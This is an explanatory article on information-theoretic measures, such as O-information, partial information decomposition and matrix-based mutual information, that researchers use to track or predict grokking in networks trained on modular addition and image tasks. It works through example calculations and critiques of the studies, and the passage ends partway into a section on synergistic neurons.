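# Information-theoretic measures of neuron interaction as indicators of grokking

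## Grokking and the information that neurons share

Grokking is delayed generalization in neural networks. A network fits its training examples early, keeps failing on unseen examples long after, and then improves on those too with further training, often to near-perfect accuracy. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to track this change, and in some cases to predict it, by measuring how much information the network's neurons, layers or outputs share. They use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, and later extensions of it to groups of three or more variables.

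### The delayed jump on modular addition

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported grokking in *Grokking*. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained small transformers (the architecture that underlies language models) to complete tables of binary operations. One of these operations, modular addition, has since become the standard test bed. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to predict (a + b) mod p, the remainder when the sum is divided by p. With p = 97, the pair 90 and 10 gives 3. The table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, split randomly into a training set and a test set. Power and colleagues represented each number as a separate abstract symbol, so the input did not show that 4 comes after 3, and the network could learn the structure of the operation only from the table's entries.

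Their most extreme example is division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 optimization steps. Test accuracy hardly moved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When the model learned to compose permutations of five objects from around 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With large training sets, the two accuracy curves stay much closer together. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step, more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other interventions the team tried.

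A year later Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs modulo 113. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and the generalization jump, when test accuracy rises sharply, came after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set). Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. However, Power and colleagues had obtained their million-step curve for division without weight decay, so weight decay is not required in every set-up, though it seems to bring the jump within a practical number of training steps.

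The delay also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the algorithmic tasks where it first appeared. Researchers still use modular addition mostly for convenience, because they can list every possible input and know both the rule and the exact probability of every answer.

### Progress measures and what they presuppose

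*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) points out that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok or may never generalize. The usual training curves don't show which during this plateau, so researchers look for a progress measure, a quantity tracked during training that is meant to show progress towards generalization before or while test accuracy rises.

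The idea goes back to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied sparse parity. In that task the input is a string of n random bits, and the label is the XOR of k of them, which equals 1 when an odd number of the k bits are 1. The network is not told which k bits matter. The task is hard because the XOR of any wrong subset, even a nearly correct one, has zero correlation with the label. Error stays flat for a long time and then drops. Barak and colleagues showed that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, steadily amplifies the relevant bits while loss and error show no change. If training were a random search for the right subset, a few runs should succeed early, but they found none that did among a million random trials.

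Nanda and colleagues derived their progress measures by analyzing how a trained network computes its answers. They found that it performs modular addition as rotation around a circle. The network first converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same with b, for a few frequencies of the form w = 2πk/113. Its middle layers then use the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum to combine these values into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For each candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. When these waves are added over the frequencies, they reinforce one another at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. The main network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the network's outputs except the components at these frequencies, the loss (the error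 score that training minimizes) fell by 70%, which is good evidence that they had found the mechanism.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its outputs, so a fall means that the Fourier circuit has begun to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for examples it had memorized. Together they divide training into a memorization phase up to epoch 1,400, a circuit formation phase up to epoch 9,400, and a cleanup phase up to epoch 14,000, in which weight decay removes the memorized solution. Test loss drops only in the cleanup phase, thousands of epochs after the circuit starts to form.

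This is about as clear an account of grokking as anyone has given, but its measures depend on the key frequencies of the finished network. Restricted loss at epoch 3,000 can therefore be computed only after training has ended. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the typical procedure as deriving the measure from the completed mechanism and then evaluating it on earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

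A second difficulty is that the measures apply to only one task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other groups, calls Fourier transforms elegant but "specific to the modular addition task". Even on that task, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work had found far more frequencies in fully connected networks than in one-layer transformers, and different circuits under different training settings. Defining a restricted loss for a new rule requires knowing the rule. For example, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts the measure to a task whose answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid, and has to replace the Fourier terms with the checkerboard.

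The ordinary Fourier transform suits networks trained on modular addition but can mislead when applied to modular multiplication. Analysts who used it on multiplication networks saw a dense spectrum containing all frequencies and concluded that the networks had learned a different, less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the dense spectrum to the choice of transform. Every nonzero number modulo a prime p is a power of a single number, called a primitive root, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents modulo p − 1. If analysts sort the numbers by exponent before applying the transform, the spectrum becomes sparse again and the network turns out to be doing addition. Power and colleagues had already noted that a network that receives abstract symbols cannot distinguish addition modulo p − 1 from multiplication modulo p.

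Nanda and colleagues concluded that scaling to larger models seemed to require automated analysis and task-independent measures. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, also object to task-specific measures. They add that finding circuits relies on human effort, is open to subjective bias, and ignores interactions between components, and they propose information theory as the remedy. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), which proposes a different set of task-independent measures, concedes that such measures are less interpretable. A change in a general statistic still has to be explained, whereas a fall in restricted loss means that a particular algorithm is taking shape.

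### A neuron as a random variable

A trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activation, the number that a neuron passes on to the next layer. A neuron's "uncertainty" comes from choosing the input at random. If we freeze the network at some checkpoint and draw a pair (a, b) at random from the table, each neuron's activation depends on the draw. The relative frequencies of a neuron's activations over many draws, or over all 9,409 pairs taken once each, form its probability distribution. Clauw and colleagues do this with a hidden layer of 250 neurons, representing each neuron as a vector with one entry per input sample. Since the same entry in every vector corresponds to the same input, the vectors also give the joint distribution of any group of neurons.

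The distribution is therefore specific to one checkpoint and one choice of inputs. If the same inputs are used at every checkpoint, any change in the measures comes from changes in the weights.

For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

It is the average uncertainty about X, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a constant has none, and a number drawn uniformly from 97 possibilities has log₂ 97, about 6.60 bits. The joint entropy H(X, Y) applies the same formula to the pair. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

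$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

Mutual information, I(X;Y), is zero when X and Y are independent, and equals H(X) when Y is an exact copy of X. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information between X and Y once Z is known, averaged over the values of Z. It can be smaller than I(X;Y), because Z may account for what X and Y have in common. It can also be larger, which makes groups of three variables interesting.

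Redundancy is information that several variables each carry. If three neurons all respond to whether a + b is even, any one of them is enough to determine this. Synergy is information that variables carry only when taken together. Correlations between pairs of neurons can detect redundancy but can miss synergy entirely.

*Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that mutual information and related measures do not change under an invertible transformation of an individual variable. They stay the same if the numbers in modular multiplication are sorted by exponent instead of size, or if a neuron's activation is rescaled. The analyst therefore need not guess the right coordinates for each variable, though the review adds that estimating these quantities from data is considerably harder than defining them.

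### O-information

The quantity that Clauw and colleagues track is the O-information, written Ω, which Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced under that name (the O stands for "organisational structure"). For n variables it reads

$$\Omega(X_1,\dots,X_n) = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(X_j) - H(X_{-j})\big],$$

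where $X_{-j}$ stands for all the variables except $X_j$. A positive value means that redundancy outweighs synergy in the group, a negative value that synergy outweighs redundancy. For three variables the formula reduces to

$$\Omega(X,Y,Z) = I(X;Y) - I(X;Y|Z).$$

Ω is positive if knowing Z makes X and Y look less related, because Z contains some of the information they share. It is negative if knowing Z makes them look more related, because the three variables have a joint pattern that X and Y alone do not show. Ω is the same whichever of the three variables is chosen as Z.

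If X, Y and Z are copies of the same fair bit, the mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit. Once Z is known, X and Y are known too, so their mutual information given Z is 0, and Ω = 1 − 0 = +1 bit.

Now let X and Y be two independent fair bits and let Z be their XOR, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. Because X and Y are independent, I(X;Y) = 0. Once Z is known, X determines Y, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 and Ω = 0 − 1 = −1 bit. Every pair among the three variables is independent, so a table of pairwise mutual informations would contain only zeros, and the dependence appears only when all three are considered together.

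Modular addition is the same construction with 97 values in place of two. Let a and b be independent and uniform, and let c = (a + b) mod 97. Then I(a;b) = 0. When c is known, a is still uniform over 97 values, because for each a exactly one b gives the right sum. Learning b then settles a entirely. The conditional mutual information is therefore the full log₂ 97 bits, and

$$\Omega(a,b,c) = 0 - \log_2 97 \approx -6.60 \text{ bits}.$$

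The general formula gives the same value. The joint entropy of the triple is 2 log₂ 97, since a and b determine c. Each variable alone has entropy log₂ 97 and each pair has 2 log₂ 97, so the sum is 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1, in units of log₂ 97. For multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 97, the same calculation gives −log₂ 96, about −6.58 bits, without requiring a change of transform.

Rosas and colleagues proved that Ω lies between −(n − 2) log₂ m and +(n − 2) log₂ m for n variables with m possible values each. Copies of a uniform variable reach the upper limit, and independent uniform variables together with their modular sum reach the lower one. Two such inputs and their sum modulo 97 are therefore as synergistic as three 97-valued variables can be, so it is natural to look for synergy in a network that has learned modular addition.

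The inference from the task to the neurons is weak, though. The value −6.60 describes a, b and c, whose joint distribution training doesn't change, and the neurons are different variables. Suppose that three neurons in a perfectly accurate network each encode the answer c. They are copies, so their Ω is +6.60 bits. If instead one neuron encodes a, another b and a third c, their Ω is −6.60 bits, and the network may be just as accurate. Only measurement can show which arrangement training produces.

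Ω is independent of the choice of coordinates only when each variable is transformed separately. A transformation that mixes variables can change Ω, even if it is reversible. For example, replacing the third bit of the XOR triple with the XOR of all three bits loses no information because the step can be undone, but the third bit is then always 0 and Ω goes from −1 to 0. In a hidden layer, Ω therefore depends on how the information is distributed across the particular neurons. Rotating the layer's coordinates may change Ω even though the layer as a whole carries the same information.

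### A net balance

Since Ω is a single signed number, redundancy and synergy in one group can cancel. For example, the copy triple and the XOR triple, if independent of each other, form a six-bit system with a joint entropy of 1 + 2 = 3 bits. Each bit has an entropy of 1, and any five of the bits together still have an entropy of 3, so the formula gives 4 × 3 + 6 × (1 − 3) = 0. Rosas and colleagues proved that the Ω values of independent groups add up, here +1 and −1, and they liken the cancellation to destructive interference between waves.

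Ω is also zero for any two variables, however strongly related, because the factor n − 2 vanishes and the remaining terms, H(X) − H(Y) and H(Y) − H(X), cancel. A layer made up of independent pairs of duplicate neurons would have Ω = 0 too. *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024) notes that Ω captures only high-order effects and becomes informative with three or more variables.

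Ω is the total correlation minus the dual total correlation, and comparing these two quantities distinguishes some of these cases. The total correlation is the sum of the individual entropies minus the joint entropy. The dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the sum of each variable's entropy given all the others. Three copies of a bit have a total correlation of 2 bits and a dual total correlation of 1 bit, while the XOR triple has 1 and 2. In the six-bit system both are 3 bits, so Ω = 0 even though the variables are strongly dependent, whereas for six independent coins both are zero. A curve of Ω over training therefore doesn't show whether a fall comes from more synergy or less redundancy.

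### Information about a target

Ω treats all variables alike. Nothing in the formula singles out an input, an output or a correct answer, which is convenient for a task-free measure but also means that Ω may register dependence among neurons that has no bearing on the task. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer (2010) proposed in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, starts instead from a chosen target Y and asks how much several sources tell about it, and in what form. With two sources X₁ and X₂ there are four parts: a redundant part (Red) that either source provides, a unique part for each source (Un₁ and Un₂), and a synergistic part (Syn) that only the two together provide. They satisfy

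$$I(X_1;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1,$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_2,$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn},$$

where I(X₁,X₂;Y) is the information that the pair of sources carries about the target. Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves Red − Syn, and this difference equals the three-variable Ω. (Williams and Beer work with the interaction information, which for three variables is the same number with the opposite sign, a common source of confusion between papers.)

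In the worked examples, the equations determine the parts as long as none of them is negative. With c as the target and a and b as sources, neither source alone provides any information about c, so redundancy and both unique parts are zero and all 6.60 bits are synergy. With three copies of a bit, the single bit of information about the target is all redundancy. The decomposition is most useful in mixed cases. Williams and Beer give a distribution in which two sources provide half a bit of redundant and half a bit of synergistic information about the target. Ω is zero there, although both kinds of information are present.

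The amounts of redundancy and synergy depend on which variable is the target. In another example from Williams and Beer, S takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, one bit R₁ is on exactly when S = 2, and a second bit R₂ is on exactly when S = 1. With S as the target, they find about 0.585 bits of redundancy and 0.333 bits of synergy. With R₁ as the target and S and R₂ as the sources, the synergy is zero because S alone determines R₁, and the redundancy is about 0.252 bits. Redundancy minus synergy is about 0.252 bits in both cases because it equals Ω, which does not depend on the choice of target. A statement that a group of neurons is "synergistic" in the sense of the decomposition is therefore incomplete without a specified target.

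The three equations have four unknowns, so in general one has to define redundancy before calculating the other parts. Williams and Beer take the smallest amount of information that any source provides about each outcome of the target, and average over outcomes. A common alternative is the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). Under that definition, two sources with equal amounts of information about the target have no unique information, even if they provide quite different information about it. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) contains a proof that no definition can meet all the conditions one might reasonably want once there are three sources. These conditions are the axioms of Williams and Beer, non-negative parts, and the requirement that the redundancy of two sources equal their mutual information when the target is just the pair. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in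 AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, conclude that no definition is preferable everywhere and that researchers have to choose one to suit the data.

The other obstacle is the number of parts in a full decomposition. Williams and Beer count more than 5 × 10²² for a system of nine variables, and Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. Studies of real layers either decompose small subsets or use a summary such as Ω. For n variables, Ω requires 2n + 1 entropies (501 for 250 neurons): one for the whole group, one for each variable, and one for each group with a single variable left out.

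## Mutual information between layers, computed from similarity matrices

The earliest attempts to follow grokking with information theory compared whole layers instead of individual neurons. Two studies from 2023 and 2024, which share two authors, avoided estimating probability distributions by replacing Shannon's entropy with a quantity that depends only on how similar a layer's representations of different samples are. The first study contains an explicit proposal for predicting grokking, and the second reports a result that seems to conflict with its own theory. Both are now mostly of historical interest because researchers have since moved on to groups of neurons.

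### Entropy from similarities

The quantity goes back to Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*. To compute it for one layer, we run n samples through the network, record the layer's activations on each sample as a vector, and scale every vector to length 1. The inner products of all pairs of vectors form the similarity matrix K, an n × n table with ones on its diagonal. An off-diagonal entry of 1 means that two samples have the same representation up to scale, and an entry of 0 means that their representations are at right angles. K has n eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. None is negative and they add up to n, so after division by n they behave like probabilities. Matrix entropy is Shannon's formula applied to them:

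$$H(K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lambda_i}{n}\,\log_2 \frac{\lambda_i}{n}.$$

If all samples have the same representation, K has a single nonzero eigenvalue and the entropy is 0. If all representations are at right angles to one another, the entropy is log₂ n, its maximum. (Raising 2 to the power of the matrix entropy gives an effective number of dimensions.)

For the joint entropy of two layers, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues multiply the two similarity matrices entry by entry, an operation written ⊙. An entry of the product is large only if both layers represent the two samples as similar, so it is enough for one layer to tell them apart. Matrix mutual information then copies Shannon's formula:

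$$I(K_1;K_2) = H(K_1) + H(K_2) - H(K_1 \odot K_2).$$

With two samples, each matrix has one free number, the similarity s between the samples, and its normalized eigenvalues (the eigenvalues divided by n) are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. For s = 0.8 these are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. If a second layer has the same matrix, the entrywise product of the two matrices has an off-diagonal entry of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Its normalized eigenvalues are 0.82 and 0.18, so the joint entropy is 0.680 bits and the mutual information is 0.469 + 0.469 − 0.680 = 0.258 bits. The same steps give the other rows below.

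| Similarity in layer A | Similarity in layer B | H(A) | H(B) | Joint entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.680 | 0.258 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.469 |

In the first row, a layer's mutual information with an exact copy of itself is only a little over half its entropy. With Shannon's quantities, the two would be equal. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues prove that the matrix-based value cannot exceed the entropy, but it is generally smaller because the entrywise product squares the similarities. In the third row, layer B has more mutual information with a layer that keeps the two samples completely apart than with an exact copy of itself.

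The discrepancy disappears when every similarity is 0 or 1, because squaring leaves those values unchanged. The samples then fall into groups, and matrix entropy equals the Shannon entropy of the group to which a randomly chosen sample belongs. A similarity matrix built from class labels has only these values. Hidden layers produce intermediate values, and for them the matrix quantities differ from Shannon's despite sharing their names. Skean, Hoyos Osorio and colleagues (2023) warn in *DiME*, which both grokking studies cite for their definitions, that these quantities "are not estimators of Shannon's entropy nor mutual information". They note that two identical continuous variables have infinite Shannon mutual information, whereas the matrix version never exceeds log n, where n is the number of samples used.

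Unlike Shannon's mutual information, matrix entropy also depends on how neurons are scaled. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents one sample as (1, 0) and another as (0.8, 0.6), which gives a similarity of 0.8. Multiplying the second neuron's activation by 10 lowers the similarity to about 0.13 and raises the matrix entropy from 0.469 to 0.987 bits, even though it neither adds nor removes information. Rotating the layer's coordinates has no effect, because rotations preserve inner products.

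The measure nonetheless has practical advantages. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues derive convergence bounds that do not depend on the number of input dimensions, while high dimensionality is a serious obstacle for estimators that start from a probability distribution. The grokking studies also use the plain inner product, which has no parameters to tune. Skean and colleagues instead measure similarity with a Gaussian kernel, and a narrow enough kernel makes all samples look unrelated and pushes the mutual information to log n whatever the data. However, the inner product can be negative, whereas Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues prove their inequalities for matrices without negative entries. Whatever the choice of similarity, finding the eigenvalues of an n × n matrix takes time proportional to n³, so researchers usually compute the entropy within batches of samples.

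### A change that coincides with the jump

In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) looked for a measure that changes at the same time as test accuracy. Earlier work had tied grokking to a decline in the weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights, but in their runs this decline usually began before test accuracy rose.

They used two set-ups. The first was the handwritten-digit task MNIST, with the grokking recipe from *Omnigrok* and a fully connected network of depth 3 and width 200. *Two Speeds of Learning* has since attributed the delay in this example to a miscalibrated readout. The second was addition modulo 113, with the same one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, again trained on 30% of all pairs.

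Their main measure is the matrix mutual information between the first layer's representations and the network's outputs after random noise has disturbed the inputs. If Δ stands for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and G₁(Δ) and G₂(Δ) are the similarity matrices of the first layer and the output on the noisy training inputs, then the perturbed mutual information is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\, I\big(G_1(\Delta);\,G_2(\Delta)\big).$$

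The noise level was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.4 on modular addition. To save computation, Tan and Huang drew the noise once instead of averaging over many draws, and averaged the values from separate batches. They also tracked the matrix entropy of the noisy outputs alone, which they call perturbed entropy.

On both tasks, perturbed mutual information and perturbed entropy changed sharply when test accuracy rose. Tan and Huang conclude that the two are better indicators of grokking than the weight norm. This is reasonable for detecting grokking as it happens. The measures use only training inputs, so they could reveal a jump in generalization to someone without a test set. The weight norm is more useful for forecasting because, by their account, it changes before the jump. It also takes much less compute. The evidence that the perturbed measures change at the same time as test accuracy consists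 of training curves on two tasks, with no estimate of how closely the changes coincide or how much the timing varies between runs.

It is also unclear whether mutual information between layers is what matters. Tan and Huang observe that if the first matrix is the identity (all samples are at right angles), the mutual information equals the entropy of the second matrix, as in the third row of the table above. They add that similarity matrices of raw images are usually the identity. That seems doubtful for MNIST, because pixel values are non-negative unless they are centered, so two overlapping digits have a positive inner product. In any case, the closer the first-layer matrix is to the identity, the less the mutual information adds beyond the output entropy, and both measures changed at the jump.

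They also tried a variant on MNIST, the matrix mutual information between the noisy outputs and the correct labels. It was less timely than the version with the first layer. This is a little surprising, because the labels are what the network has to predict. One possible reason is that a network with perfect training accuracy already matches its training labels, so the relation between outputs and labels would have little room to change later.

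### Robustness as the explanation

The noise comes from a theory of grokking based on robustness, the tendency of a network's outputs to change little when its inputs change slightly. For a network that fits its training data perfectly, Tan and Huang bound the average sensitivity of the outputs by the squared weight norm times the sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. They prove that the network answers correctly on any test sample close enough to a training sample, and that the permitted distance grows as weight norm and sharpness fall. Both fall during training, so more test samples come within range and test accuracy rises.

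This is plausible for images, since a slightly altered 7 is still a 7, but it doesn't work for modular addition. When each number is represented as a separate symbol, the training pairs nearest to (a, b) are those that share one of its two numbers, and their sums all differ from that of (a, b). A test pair that inherited its nearest neighbour's answer would therefore always be wrong. Tan and Huang's theoretical accuracy curve closely resembles the real one for modular addition, but this is weak evidence because they had so much freedom to fit it. They assume a formula for how weight norm and sharpness decline, assume a normal distribution of distances, and choose the constants.

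Tan and Huang have better evidence from an intervention. Training on noisy inputs made the network generalize earlier on both tasks. On modular addition, they also checked whether the network gave the same answer to a + b and b + a. Under standard training, it did not do so reliably until it grokked, even on training pairs. With noise, it did so as soon as training accuracy reached 100%. Generalization came earlier still when they replaced the noise with a penalty for giving different outputs to the two orderings. They infer that noise helps by teaching the network that the order of the numbers is irrelevant. If they are right, the benefit on this task comes from a symmetry of addition and may have little to do with robustness in general.

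### Predicting grokking from a gap

Tan and Huang also ask whether the early stage of training shows that a network will eventually grok. They compare the mutual information with and without noise:

$$\mathrm{MID}(\sigma) = \big|\mathrm{PMI}(\sigma) - \mathrm{PMI}(0)\big|,$$

and define an analogous gap for the entropy of the outputs. They consider only the period before training accuracy reaches 100%. On modular addition both gaps went through a phase of consistent decrease in this period. On MNIST both were very small throughout. Their hypothesis is that grokking happens when the gaps are very small or fall sharply before the network has fitted its training data.

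Each half of this criterion matches one of the two tasks on which Tan and Huang developed it. They give no threshold for "very small". A useful predictor also has to separate networks that will grok from networks that will only memorize, but they report no run that memorized its training data and never generalized. Without such runs, the criterion's false positive rate can't be estimated.

They support the hypothesis with a bound. For each training input xᵢ, let δᵢ be the distance that the noise moves its first-layer representation plus the distance that it moves the output. Then

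$$\mathrm{MID}(\sigma) \le 16\;\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i.$$

The proof shows that small shifts in the representations cause small shifts in the inner products, which in turn cause small shifts in entropy. It uses order-2 matrix entropy, which depends only on the sum of the matrix's squared entries, instead of the order-1 version shown in the plots. The justification for the switch is a comparison of several orders on MNIST, which showed similar trends.

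The bound implies that a robust network has a small gap. Tan and Huang need the reverse, that a small gap indicates a network on its way to grokking. For that, a small gap would have to imply robustness and robustness would have to imply later generalization, neither of which the bound establishes.

A network that gives the same output to every input is a counterexample to the second step. It is perfectly robust at the output, but it has learned nothing. Its output matrix consists of ones with or without noise, so its mutual information is 0 in both cases and the gap is zero. A less trivial counterexample is a lookup table that stores each training pair and tolerates noise around it. It would also have a small gap, but it would never generalize on modular addition. The bound does support the conclusion that a large gap means the noise has moved the representations substantially.

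The bound is also very loose. It adds up the shifts of all samples, while the mutual information of a batch of 200 cannot exceed log 200, or about 5.3 with the natural logarithm used in the proof. The bound therefore restricts the gap only if the noise moves the two representations of an average sample by a total of less than 5.3 / (16 × 200), about 0.0017. For comparison, noise of 0.1 on each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has a Euclidean length of about 2.8.

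### Two ratios for the last layer

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning*, applied the same matrix quantities to a different pair of objects. They compared the representations that reach a network's last layer with the weight vectors that the last layer holds for each class. One similarity matrix, K₁, comes from the representations of the samples. The other, K₂, has the weight vector of each sample's correct class in place of its representation. From these they form the matrix mutual information ratio (MIR) and the matrix entropy difference ratio (HDR):

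$$\mathrm{MIR} = \frac{I(K_1;K_2)}{\min\{H(K_1),H(K_2)\}}, \qquad \mathrm{HDR} = \frac{|H(K_1)-H(K_2)|}{\max\{H(K_1),H(K_2)\}}.$$

Their reference point is neural collapse, a state that classifiers often approach late in training and that some researchers have since used to explain grokking. The representations of each class shrink to a single point, the class points spread out evenly, and the weight vectors of the last layer line up with them. With C classes centered on zero, any two class points then have a similarity of −1/(C − 1). Both matrices have C − 1 equal nonzero eigenvalues, hence an entropy of log(C − 1), and HDR is 0. The entrywise product turns the similarity of −1/(C − 1) into +1/(C − 1)², and Song and colleagues work out its eigenvalues to obtain

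$$\mathrm{MIR} = \frac{1}{C-1} + \frac{(C-2)\log(C-2)}{(C-1)\log(C-1)}.$$

MIR is about 0.952 for ten classes and about 0.998 for the 113 possible answers of addition modulo 113. It is slightly below 1 even though the two matrices are identical, for the same reason that a layer's mutual information with its copy is less than its entropy in the two-sample example.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, image collections with 10 and 100 classes, MIR rose with test accuracy towards its theoretical value while HDR fell, almost to 0 on CIFAR-100, as the theory predicts. In an extended version, *Exploring Information-Theoretic Metrics Associated with Neural Collapse in Supervised Training*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that the individual entropies had not reached log 9 and log 99 by the end of training, and judged matrix entropy alone insufficient for detecting collapse. They also trained networks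 at several softmax temperatures, which control how sharply the network's probabilities favour the leading class. Higher temperatures considerably lowered the matrix entropy of the representations but hardly affected accuracy.

MIR and accuracy can also diverge. Song and colleagues averaged the weights of two CIFAR-10 networks that had the same initial weights but saw the training data in different orders. When the two networks were weighted about equally, the averaged network did no better than random guessing, yet MIR went up. They found this difficult to explain. When they added a term to the training objective that rewarded higher mutual information, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all labels rose only from 95.35% to 95.52%. The gain was larger when only a few images had labels.

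### A minimum where collapse predicts a maximum

To study grokking, Song and colleagues again used the modular-addition set-up of Nanda and colleagues. While the network was fitting its training data, MIR rose and HDR fell, as on the image tasks. MIR then began to fall and HDR to rise. Once the network had grokked, MIR was at its lowest and HDR dropped rapidly from its highest point.

Song and colleagues interpret the reversal as the network "seeking new optimal points" and conclude that the ratios can describe grokking, but they don't claim that the ratios can predict it. They also don't explain why MIR is lowest in a network with perfect test accuracy, even though their theorem gives a value of 0.998 under neural collapse.

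The likely explanation is that the theorem assumes a different arrangement of the classes from the one the network learns. Under collapse, the 113 class points spread evenly in 112 dimensions, so any two are nearly at right angles. Nanda and colleagues found a much more compact arrangement in their network, where the matrix that converts hidden-layer neurons into output scores has a rank of about 10, with one cosine and one sine direction for each of the five key frequencies. All 113 answers share these ten directions, and many pairs of answers overlap considerably.

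We can calculate MIR for an idealized version of this solution, in which the vector for answer c consists of cos(wc) and sin(wc) at five equally strong frequencies w, and representations and weight vectors agree perfectly. The similarity between answers c and c′ is then the average of cos(w(c − c′)) over the five frequencies. The similarity matrix has ten equal nonzero eigenvalues, so its entropy is log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, compared with 6.81 bits under collapse.

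The entrywise product squares the similarities. Squaring a sum of waves creates waves at the sums and differences of their frequencies, so the product has 51 nonzero eigenvalues if no two of these new frequencies coincide, while each original matrix has ten. The joint entropy is then 5.51 bits. The mutual information is 3.32 + 3.32 − 5.51, about 1.13 bits, and MIR is 0.34. For the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' main network, MIR is about 0.36, because 42 is three times 14, which makes some of the new frequencies coincide. HDR is 0 in both cases because the two matrices are identical.

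So a network can align its representations perfectly with its last layer and still have a low MIR, because the ratio falls as the answers occupy fewer dimensions. This would explain both the minimum of MIR and the rapid fall of HDR after grokking. However, the calculation assumes an idealized network. Real networks give their frequencies unequal strengths and may keep remnants of the memorized solution. Also, the rank of 10 is that of the combined map from neurons to outputs, while Song and colleagues used the weights of the fully connected layer. The eigenvalues of the two matrices in their own run would show whether the explanation holds.

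If the explanation is right, MIR depends more on the task than it appears to. Its formula applies to any classifier, but as a model improves, MIR can rise if the solution keeps the classes nearly at right angles or fall if the solution is a small set of waves. Interpreting a fall in MIR during the plateau as progress therefore requires knowing which kind of solution the task favours. Restricted loss is even more task-dependent, since it requires the exact frequencies.

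### From pairs of layers to groups of neurons

Clauw and colleagues reviewed earlier progress measures in 2024 and described Tan and Huang's as pairwise mutual information, while using O-information in their own work. Tan and Huang's measure pairs whole layers. The similarity matrix compares samples and has no entries for individual neurons.

No quantity computed from the similarity matrix alone can show whether a layer's neurons carry their information redundantly or synergistically, because rotating the layer's coordinates can change Ω but leaves the matrix unchanged.

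## Synergy and redundancy among hidden neurons in modular addition

In 2024, Clauw and colleagues conducted the first study to apply O-information to grokking, measuring a layer's neurons directly to find out how they divide up their information. They describe a sequence of phases leading up to the generalization jump, suggest that an early peak in synergy predicts the jump, and report signs that synergistic groups of neurons help to cause it. They studied only one task and one small architecture, and they call the work preliminary.

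### Synergistic neurons in a digit classifier

The method grew out of an earlier study by the same three researchers, *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia, 2022), which examined which groups of neurons a trained classifier relies on. They trained 20 networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to an accuracy of at least 96%. Within each layer, they computed Ω for many groups of k neurons plus the correct label. They took the lowest value for a given k as the layer's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. Trying every group was feasible up to six neurons, a size with 38,760 combinations per layer. For larger groups, they added one neuron at a time to the best group found so far.

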